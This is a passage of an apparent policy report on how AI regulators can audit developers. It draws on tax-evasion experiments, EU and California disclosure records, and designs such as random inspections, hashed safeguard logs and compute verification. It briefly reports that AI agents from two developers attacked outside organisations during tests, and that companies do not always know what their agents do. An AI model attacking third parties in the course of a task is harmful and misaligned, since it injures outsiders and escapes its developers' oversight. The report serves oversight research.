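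The audits also showed which income people had been hiding. Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority. According to the working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that only the taxpayers reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the remaining 5% accounted for about 87% of the evasion.

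Kleven and his co-authors conclude that Danes evade little tax mainly because they have little opportunity to, and much less because they are unwilling. When the authority already has the employer's figure, it can discover a false return by comparing two numbers, and an audit adds almost nothing. The trial randomised audits and letters but not the kind of income, so part of the gap between 0.3% and 37% could reflect who becomes self-employed. But differences in honesty would have to be extreme to explain a gap that large. The 37% counts only the evasion that auditors found, and they may have missed some.

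### When a threat lowered the figure

In an earlier trial run by Minnesota's Department of Revenue, most taxpayers responded the same way, but the rich did the opposite. In 1995, the department wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), written by the project's director, lists the economists who analysed the trial among his advisers.

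*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, compared the change in tax from the previous year among people who received the letter with the change among people who received no letter. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter paid more, which suggests that some of them had been underpaying. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. It was not statistically significant among those who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay estimated tax in instalments. This is to be expected from the Danish figures, since employers or banks would have reported most of those people's income.

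High-income taxpayers who received the letter reported much less income than the comparison group. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests explaining this by treating an audit as a negotiation. Becker's model assumes that an audit either finds a violation or misses it. But for someone with several businesses and a tax adviser, the correct amount may be open to argument, in which case the return is an opening bid.

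Suppose a taxpayer could defend any figure between $80,000 and $120,000 as the tax she owes. In a normal year she files $95,000, because a much lower figure might attract an audit. Then a letter tells her that she will be audited. If she expects the auditor to start at $120,000 and settle halfway between that and her figure, filing $95,000 will cost her $107,500 and filing $80,000 will cost her $100,000. A higher figure no longer helps her avoid an audit, so she files $80,000. A warning can therefore reduce what a well-advised taxpayer reports, even if every figure she considers is legally defensible.

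The letter might also have prompted rich taxpayers to see an accountant, who found deductions they had overlooked. Their lower returns would then have been more accurate than their usual ones. The result could also be due to chance. The economists called it surprising, and an unexpected result in one part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one researchers predicted. The negotiation model fits the pattern, but the trial didn't test it against the alternatives.

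### After the auditors leave

The letters were about future audits. For a regulator that returns every year, what people report after an audit matters just as much. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo built in 1972 on Becker's reasoning, is of little help here. As Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out, it assumes that taxpayers already know the audit rate and the penalty, so they learn nothing from an audit and shouldn't change what they report next.

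In laboratory experiments, however, participants who had just been audited often declared less in the following round. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers' belief that a shell never lands in the same place twice. Participants might think a second audit is unlikely so soon, or they might want to win back the money they lost in the first one.

A taxpayer who doesn't know the audit rate should react the other way and raise her estimate of it after an audit, as Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) explain in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*. Suppose she thinks the yearly rate is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, which averages 15%. An audit is five times as likely under the higher rate, so after one she should put the chance of the higher rate at 83%, which raises her estimate of the risk to about 22%. Many experimenters announce the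 rate, in which case an audit gives participants no new information about it, and any change in their estimate is a mistake.

Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, tested whether the way people are selected for audit explains why studies of real taxpayers usually find that compliance rises after an audit, while laboratory studies often find that it falls. When audits were random, participants lowered their estimate of the audit risk after being audited. The outcome was different when selection depended on what they reported, because they could learn how the rule worked. Real tax authorities mostly choose returns that look suspicious, so an audited person has reason to think that the authority has noticed something.

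Kasper and Rablen also point to a statistical problem. Nobody can declare more than all of their income, so participants who were fully honest before the audit can only stay the same or declare a smaller share. A group with many honest members may therefore appear to react badly to an audit even if it led everyone else to declare more.

The bomb-crater effect is in some doubt. Kasper and Alm, in *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?*, tested for the effect and its usual explanations in a laboratory and found no evidence of the effect. In another of their laboratory experiments, described in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, audits that uncovered most of the undeclared income raised later compliance, while ineffective audits, which show evaders that they can be audited without being caught, lowered it.

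American tax records show a similar split. Among about 7,500 self-employed people, those who owed more tax after an audit reported an estimated 64% more taxable income the next year than they would have without it. Those who owed nothing more reported about 15% less. Some in the second group may have been honest people who concluded that they had been too cautious, and others may have been evaders whom the auditors missed. The tax authority chose whom to audit, so these estimates rest on a statistical comparison rather than random assignment.

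Over several years, Norway's tax administration checked one item on randomly chosen returns. People who had got the item wrong reported it more accurately for six years afterwards. They paid no penalty, so fear of punishment is unlikely to be the only reason. Some had probably misunderstood the rule, while others now knew that the authority could check that item.

### What carries over to a few large AI developers

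The Danish trial could detect modest effects because it had tens of thousands of participants. A regulator that supervises six developers could randomly assign three to stricter audits, but there are only 20 ways to choose those three. Even if all three reported more honestly than the other developers, that result would have a 5% chance of occurring by luck. Evidence from other industries will therefore remain important, and how well it transfers depends on the mechanism behind each result.

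Misjudging the odds of an audit seems the mechanism least likely to apply to AI developers. A large developer has lawyers who read the statute and won't mistake a yearly audit for a random one. A developer may still relax after an audit, as nursing homes do, because it correctly expects the next one to be a year away.

Learning about how thorough audits are is more likely to carry over to AI developers. The first audits in Illinois will start in 2028, and neither the auditors nor the companies will have done one before. If a developer undercounts its compute and the auditor misses it, the developer learns that audits can miss such errors. In the earlier European example, where the gain is €30 million and the fine €300 million, a provider that expects audits to find half of all false reports must face a 20% chance of an audit to stay honest. If a weak audit lowers that expectation to one in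 five, the provider must face a 50% chance. A hurried first round could therefore do more harm than a late one. Developers can also learn from each other's audits, since Illinois requires them to publish the reports in redacted form.

Minnesota's high-income taxpayers resemble AI developers more closely than the other people in these trials do. They had complicated affairs, expert advice and room to argue about the right figure. A developer is in a similar position if its count depends on how it treats synthetic data or distillation. If it learns that the AI Office will examine its figure, it may ask its lawyers for the lowest number they can defend instead of moving towards the middle of the range. The comparison rests on one surprising result, but it suggests that warnings will work better where the law specifies how to count.

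The Danish contrast between employer-reported and self-employment income probably applies to different disclosures by a single company. A cloud provider's invoices can contradict a false compute figure, much as an employer's report contradicts a false tax return. Results of capability tests that a company runs on its own machines are closer to self-employment income, because usually nobody outside the company has a record of them.

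Before the reform, Gujarat's audits had the same central weakness as those in Illinois, which is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. But the reform relied on conditions that AI regulators don't have yet. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, and an engineer could repeat a pollution reading within days using the same standard method. An AI auditor in Illinois has to judge whether a company followed its own framework, and two honest auditors could disagree. Learning a developer's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where this is costly. They add that auditors may guard their reputations better in a market with few firms, but they doubt that this is enough, given recent American experience with financial auditors and rating agencies.

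The Pollution Control Board could also act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories. Truthful reports reduced pollution only where a penalty of that kind was likely to follow. If penalties are capped at $1 million, a more honest audit might therefore give the public better information about a large developer without changing the developer's behaviour.

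## What AI developers disclosed before and after enforcement began

The EU's timetable is the nearest substitute for an experiment that randomly assigns AI developers to strict and lenient regulators, because developers had to make disclosures for a year before the Commission could fine them. Nobody has run such an experiment. Outsiders can count some of the documents that developers published before and after fines became possible, but establishing why they published them is much harder.

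### How open developers were in 2025

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI developers on whether they disclose each of 100 facts, such as the compute used in the final training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. They averaged just under 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models after release.

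Some companies stopped giving figures they had given before. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it reported no figure. The 2024 figure was only 6% of the EU's threshold for stricter rules, so the company probably wasn't trying to hide how close it was to that threshold.

Openness declined less than the 17-point drop suggests, because the list of companies changed. Wan and colleagues scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly: DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half the drop.

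Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the researchers also raised the standard for several indicators and added others. For instance, the indicators now distinguish more clearly between the compute for the final training run and the compute for the whole project, including experiments. A company that published exactly as much as the year before could therefore lose points.

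Companies also cooperated less in 2025. Of the companies that the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. In the 2024 edition, companies could earn points for unpublished information in these reports, and they each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers gathered the information on them in 2025. A lower score can therefore mean that a company published less, or only that it stopped helping with the index.

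Of the nine companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Four others lost fewer than ten, and IBM and Writer gained. Harder questions alone don't explain why some companies lost so much more than others, so at least some of the largest developers probably became less open.

The scores are a poor measure of how late companies disclosed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and about three weeks later published a model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits. Meta released Llama 4 in April with a model card but without a research paper like the one for Llama 3. The EU's and California's disclosure duties had not begun, so the companies were at most breaking their own promises or departing from their usual practice.

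Wan and colleagues finalised their scores before October 2025, within two months of the start of the EU's duties on developers, so their index is best read as a record of what developers disclosed before those duties could have much effect.

### A year in which nobody could be fined

The summary of training content is the EU disclosure that outsiders can follow most easily. According to the European Commission, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one using the Commission's template, to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, material copied from websites, user data and synthetic data. It doesn't cover training compute, which providers above the threshold report to the Commission, so outsiders cannot tell whether compute figures have become more accurate since August 2026.

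Outsiders can notice a missing summary without an audit. The main change on 2 August 2026 was that the Commission could fine providers for missing summaries, so comparing disclosures before and after that date reveals more about the effect of penalties than the effect of inspections.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a study supported by Mozilla, looked for every training content summary that providers had published by January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. It checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI first and found none. It found four from other providers, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not claim to be the required summary.

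They graded all five documents on the same 242 items, giving full, half or no credit for each item and more weight to the important ones. In the table, "transparency" means the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" means readers could easily find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
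| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections, including the one on user data. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the law on personal information. The document's low grade may be unfair if Microsoft never meant it to meet its disclosure duty.

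The high grades also have limits. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements, so the grades reflect two people's judgement. They graded what the developers had written, so a developer that left an embarrassing dataset off its list could still have earned an A. Discovering the omission would require access to the training records.

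According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google included very brief descriptions of their training data in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and Mistral added a section to its technical documentation. None came close to the detail the template requires. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 both came out after the duty began, so the later deadline for older models did not apply to them.

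Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, presumed that large developers were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Becker's condition predicts this behavior. But Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required, and a company with dozens of datasets and many lawyers may need longer than a small research team.

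The small developers faced no fines either, and four of them published anyway. They probably had less to lose by publishing. Apertus and SmolLM come from open projects that want others to see how they work, and Bria can advertise that it paid for its data. A company that relies on secret data to compete, or expects copyright owners to sue, has much more to lose, as in Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure.

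Disclosures under a second law suggest that the amount of detail required also mattered. California has required summaries of training data since January 2026, under a statute separate from SB 53. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed general descriptions that month, in line with the statute's requirement for a "high-level summary". That same month, researchers could find no summary from either company under the EU rules, which require more detail.

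### Summaries before and after August 2026

By the summer of 2026, more of the large developers had published EU summaries. Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard counted the models with a completed template in *eu ai act training transparency*. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which produced the January study, published a new count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives a later, undated total.

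| Time | Summaries found | Large developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, including Microsoft's document | None from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI | Blankvoort and colleagues |
| Shortly before August 2026 | 11 models from 7 providers | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI | Maynard |
| Start of enforcement | 39, with 20 missing | Anthropic and Mistral had also published | AI Accountability Lab |
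| After enforcement began | 80 | Not broken down | AI Accountability Lab |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but Blankvoort and colleagues could not find a summary for it on 20 January, so the summary was at least two months late. Google still published it before the company could be fined for its absence, as a company that looks ahead would. Publishing in January would have exposed Google to lawsuits and given competitors information for several more months without reducing any fine, while a summary still missing on 2 August could have led to one.

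This resembles nursing homes hiring staff before an inspection in that the response came before anyone could enforce the rule. But the extra staff left afterwards, whereas a published summary normally stays online, and old copies would show if a provider had taken it down. The developers delayed, but this is not evidence of window dressing.

The totals can't be compared directly, because Maynard is one person with his own dataset and the Dublin group may have searched better over time. Summaries are hard to find. The group came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral on separate pages almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. If the group found only half of the existing summaries when enforcement began, 78 already existed, and the later total of 80 would reflect almost no growth.

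The number of models that need a summary also keeps rising, so the total number of summaries can grow without any improvement in compliance. If developers always publish summaries for half of their new models, and the duty covers 10 models in January and 100 in the autumn, the total rises from 5 to 50. The share of required summaries that are published is therefore more informative than the total. In January, the Dublin group found none from the first six developers it checked. By the start of enforcement, it had found 39 of the 59 summaries it was looking for, or about two thirds.

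Summaries are also less useful when they are hard to find. The law requires developers to publish them alongside the model, and a copyright owner who searches for an hour and finds nothing will probably conclude that none exists. AI Accountability Lab still found many summaries vague or incomplete. The approaching start of enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries more reliably than their quality.

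### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on what companies offered. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but was still not ready to say whether it would get access. Neither company could yet be fined, so the difference must have had other causes, such as how risky each company thought sharing its model would be.

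The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, online by 26 August, quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as confirming that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Some requests may have gone out later than others.

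The two accounts also differ on the requests' legal form. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. Under the EU's rules for certain AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. But requests to model providers fall under Article 91 of the AI Act, so a provider that ignored one because it was called "simple" would risk a fine.

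One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and how developers monitor their models after release. Virkkunen said these requests went to the largest companies. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies were asked for the summary and for an account of how they follow copyright law.

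Under the second condition, a company without a summary could apparently avoid a formal request by joining the talks, so the threat of a request encouraged companies to talk as well as to publish. This may suit a small office with little capacity for legal cases. But it means the number of companies without a summary could have been well above 30, and a company could gain time by appearing cooperative.

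The AI Office could follow up on these requests because the procedure for imposing fines was already in place. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, rules entered into force on 10 August governing how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

The Commission at first confirmed that it had contacted more than 30 companies but named none, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In October, it emerged that these companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting, says the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. It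 adds that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

Bot Mutiny describes the requests as about the incidents, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the first requests had been general. She said the companies had answered and the AI Office was analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

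Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. The Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said one reason was that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing. In most economic models of self-reporting, a firm knows about its own violations. The threat of punishment can persuade a company to report the incidents it knows about, but it can improve reporting of unknown incidents only if it also leads the company to watch its agents more closely.

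According to Virkkunen, requests for information are always the first step, and formal investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office updated an advisory forum on its enforcement work. The newsletter also covers an appeal by civil society groups to EU leaders to support full enforcement. The appeal suggests that these groups weren't sure of full enforcement, and developers may have the same doubts.

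### California's first year

California's Attorney General could sue under SB 53 from the day the law took effect, so outsiders have fewer dates at which to compare disclosures. Researchers also can't count the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by omitting safeguards that its own framework required for models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods.

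The dispute is about what OpenAI meant by its own text, so whether it broke the law may depend on how an unclear sentence is read. Such disputes could give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, or developers could learn from them that ambiguity attracts complaints. A single allegation isn't enough evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

As of November, researchers were still asking how California should put the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. The report treats several basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials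 should sort incident reports by urgency.

Ziosi and her colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Because the law doesn't require audits, it depends for now far more on trust than on verification. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI. They are therefore not all outsiders, though that doesn't make their assessment wrong.

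### How much of the change enforcement explains

Enforcement is a plausible cause of the increase in EU summaries. No other law requires the Commission's template, and competition alone is unlikely to have led Google or OpenAI to complete it. The duty had existed since August 2025, so it can't fully explain an increase that came months later, as fines drew closer during 2026.

Developers also had more time to learn what the template required, and the AI Office held informal talks with them. Either could have produced more summaries by August even without the prospect of fines, although companies may have joined the talks partly because they expected enforcement. All providers faced the same date, so there is no group of similar companies without an approaching deadline for comparison.

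Researchers could better test whether the legal deadline leads companies to publish summaries by comparing models from the same company. A provider has until August 2027 to publish summaries for models it released before 2 August 2025, while those for newer models are already due. Public pressure and the company's general attitude should affect both groups. If the company has published summaries for nearly all of its newer models and hardly any of its older ones, the deadline is the likely reason. The comparison would not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the fine, and customers may care more about newer models, which could also explain the difference.

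Other regulators were pressing the same companies about training data around the same time. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) supervised leading developers for two years and found a lack of transparency across the industry. After it intervened, several companies improved their practices or promised to, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* lists the ten companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five have also published EU summaries or, in Microsoft's case, something similar. A company that has described its training data to one regulator can more easily do so for another. If that happened here, the EU disclosures would still be an effect of supervision, but only partly of the AI Act.

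The EU's voluntary code of practice seems a weaker explanation. Meta refused to sign it but appeared in Maynard's data before Anthropic, which had signed. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 index, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) assessed 39 models for use in German public administration and found almost no difference in overall transparency, with an average of 27.6 for signatories and 26.3 for the rest. Companies also choose whether to sign, so even a large difference could mean only that more open companies are more willing to sign.

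The effect of enforcement on incident reports is nearly impossible to isolate. The attacks on outside organisations became public in the weeks before the AI Office gained its powers. An organisation that an AI agent has broken into may notice and disclose the attack, so the developer had good reason to report it even if it expected no fine. The number of reports also rises with the number of incidents, even if companies become no more candid.

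Competition probably discouraged disclosure. Blankvoort and colleagues write that it made AI companies more secretive about training data, partly to keep an advantage and partly to avoid liability. The fall in the transparency index fits this explanation. If competition intensified during 2026, the number of new summaries may understate the effect of enforcement, because companies had more reason to keep their data secret.

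None of this material shows developers timing their reports around audits. They have had few chances to, because regular audits of AI developers under these laws haven't started and the AI Office's requests follow no published calendar. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Releasing it a week earlier would have given the company until August 2027 to publish a training summary, so the date is slight evidence that OpenAI didn't plan the release around disclosure deadlines. But with no fines for the first year, the extra time may not have been worth a rushed launch.

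## Audit designs that leave less room for preparation

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, so the state, the auditors and the developers can still influence how much of a developer's conduct an audit reveals. Six changes to an ordinary yearly audit could make preparing for it less worthwhile. Most have a precedent in another industry, though the strength of the evidence varies.

### Random visits on short notice

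The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, lets it make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, inspectors can also demand access to other parts of a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site.

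At some plants that make uranium fuel, the IAEA combines random visits with a "mailbox", where the operator regularly enters what the plant has received and produced. The operator cannot change an entry once it is made, and keeps the items on site for an agreed period. When inspectors visit, they compare the entries with the items. The operator therefore has to decide whether to lie without knowing if anyone will check.

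An AI developer could use a mailbox for its safeguards. Every evening, its systems would record the settings of its filters and send an outside custodian a *hash* of the record, a short code that will no longer match the record if anyone alters it. An auditor who visits on a random day would compare the filters' current settings with the latest entries. The mailbox matters more here than in a fuel plant because an engineer can tighten a filter while the auditor is signing in, which is too little time to move tonnes of uranium.

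Evidence for random visits comes from the private-schedule simulation, in which the auditor caught every firm that had to guess the dates, and from the more modest estimate for nursing homes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with hardware checks and constant monitoring for deception. The framework's designers consider that full combination not yet feasible.

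Developers can reasonably object to letting strangers into a building that holds valuable model files. The IAEA handles a similar problem by proposing inspectors to each country in advance and letting the country object to individuals. An AI developer could vet a dozen auditors in January without learning which of them will come or when.

### Audits of the whole period

An auditor can also announce a visit but keep secret which past days it will cover. Suppose a developer had a loose filter on 25 of the past year's 250 working days. An auditor who draws 20 of the 250 at random has about an 89% chance of picking at least one bad day. The developer can't use the notice to prepare, because the days are over and the custodian already holds the hashes.

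Accountants who audit computer services already issue two types of the widely used SOC 2 report. A "Type 1" report covers whether a company's controls are well designed on one date, and a "Type 2" report covers whether they worked over several months. The Illinois Act leaves the method to accepted auditing standards, so an auditor could probably adopt the Type 2 approach without a change in the law.

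Daily averages are less reliable for safeguards than for bank balance sheets, where they remove most of the gain from a cut timed to the reporting date. A filter that is off for one day a year is on 99.7% of the time, but a single day may be enough for someone to get dangerous instructions. The auditor should therefore report the number of days with a lapse and the length of the longest lapse, as well as the average.

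Storing settings and test results costs little compared with training a model. Legal risk is the larger burden, since any record an auditor can read might also reach a court, and managers may write less down as a result. Requiring developers to keep a short, fixed list of records would limit this, because a missing record would then be a violation. The list could leave out customers' conversations, since auditors can usually check whether a filter was on without them.

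A hash shows that nobody has changed a record, but the record may have been false from the start. Random visits can expose such records, because the auditor can compare the filter with that day's entry. Even a few visits a year would make it riskier to falsify the entries the yearly audit depends on.

### Audits triggered by events

Yearly audits suit a company's governance better than its models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so more than three might appear between yearly audits. In their comparison, findings about a model's abilities and filters go out of date fastest, because new ways of getting around safeguards keep appearing, and these findings also take the most resources to produce. Findings about who can stop a release stay current for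 longer and take few resources. It would therefore make sense to audit governance once a year and models whenever they change.

Some triggers already exist, such as the EU's compute notification and the American states' release reports. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June 2026 federal order encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

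The government runs these reviews under a framework it has not published. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Secret audit dates can deter violations because the developer doesn't know them, but keeping the framework from the public has no such benefit if the developers taking part know what it contains.

The support for event-triggered audits is mostly theoretical. In the model by Varas and colleagues, an inspection is worth its cost when quality has had time to change, and a new AI model can change a developer's risks suddenly. But the developer chooses the release date, so it can prepare for a release audit at least as well as for a yearly one. The audit still helps because the auditor tests the AI model that the public will get, as long as the developer can't weaken its safeguards afterwards without triggering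 another check.

Developers also decide which updates count as "substantial". A cumulative trigger would reduce that discretion. If each update adds training compute equal to 3% of the original run, and a new audit is due once the added compute totals 10%, the fourth update triggers an audit, however small the developer considers it.

Incidents are a harder case, because an audit after every reported incident discourages reporting. In the earlier European example, a provider facing a 10% chance of a €300 million fine would confess if the reduced penalty was at most €30 million. Suppose a confession also brings an audit that costs the provider €2 million and is likely to uncover other problems worth €10 million in fines. The provider would then confess only if the penalty was at most about €19 million. That limit rises to about €29 million if the regulator audits only the incident when the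 provider reports it promptly, but audits everything when it learns of the incident from someone else.

### Records from outside the developer

Danish taxpayers hid very little of the income that their employers also reported. AI developers might likewise hide little of their training compute if someone else also recorded it, but Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify reported figures. His April 2026 ratings separate the methods an auditor could use now from those that still need years of work.

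| Source of evidence | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's billing records | Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Usable now, for that provider's machines |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training (95% accuracy in tests on ten kinds of model) | Usable now if the customer cooperates |
| Electricity meters | Roughly how much computing a site did | Usable now as a coarse check; no published error rate |
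| Counters on the chip | Operations performed | Some chips have them, but for debugging; secure versions need 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more to spread |
| Secure processing areas on the chip | That a particular computation ran as described | Not ready for training runs on hundreds or thousands of chips |
| Training records that a verifier can replay | That the logged training produced the model | Research stage |

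Electricity use is a coarse but useful check that can reveal a large omission but can't settle a close case. Take the training run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP from the first section, with 10,000 chips running for about 28 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 9,300 megawatt-hours. If the developer had performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations at the same efficiency and left a fifth out of its report, the meter would show about 11,700 megawatt-hours, and an auditor would ask where the other 2,400 went. But if the chips had reached 42% of their top speed instead of 40%, the run would have passed the European threshold with hardly any change in electricity use.

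An auditor can get invoices and meter readings cheaply, since the cloud provider and the power company already produce them for billing. But these records may contain information about other customers, and a cloud provider that has invested in the developer isn't fully independent. Some large developers own their data centres and receive no cloud bill, so their auditors would have to combine the power company's readings with a count of the chips on site and the developers' own logs. Researchers have not thoroughly tested these methods against companies that try to avoid compute rules.

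### Making missing data costly

The EPA generally ignores missing days at outdoor air monitors, but it fills in missing data in its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. Each plant measures the gas in its chimney every hour and must hand over one allowance, which has a market price, for every ton it emits. When the monitor fails, federal rules require a substitute value, which gets higher as the monitor's record gets worse.

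| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value the plant must use |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Longer | That average, or a value higher than 90% of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is greater |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to 95% | Longer | That average, or a value higher than 95% of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is greater |
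| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The highest concentration the plant could plausibly produce |

Suppose a plant normally emits one ton an hour, emitted 1.8 tons in its highest recent hour, and has a monitor that has worked 85% of the time. If the monitor fails for 100 hours, the plant must hand over 180 allowances instead of about 100. The EPA doesn't have to prove that anyone switched the monitor off on purpose, and the operator has a good reason to repair it quickly.

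The same principle could apply to an AI developer's test results. Suppose a developer has promised that its model will refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, measured every week. It reports 48 weekly results that average 97%, with a low of 88%, and skips four weeks in which the true refusal rate was 70%.

| Treatment of the four missing weeks | Yearly average |
|---|---|
| True results | 94.9% |
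| Ignored | 97.0% |
| Filled with the worst reported week | 96.3% |
| Counted as 0% | 89.5% |

The developer broke its promise, but it passes if the auditor ignores the missing weeks or fills them with the worst reported week's result. The value used for a missing week must be at least as bad as whatever the developer might be hiding. Counting every missing week as zero would meet that requirement but would punish a company whose test server broke down, so the Acid Rain Program's graded approach seems better. The auditor could count one missed week as the worst recent result and any further missed weeks as failures.

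Developers could still fill the gaps with quick, shallow tests. A minimum standard of evidence would prevent this, like the minimum of 500 cases that exposed the simulated firms with shrinking samples. Such a minimum is still hard to apply to rare skills, for which only a few dozen expert-written tasks exist. For these skills, a developer could register the planned number of tasks and attempts before the test. A small sample would then be acceptable only if the developer chose it without knowing the result.

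### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

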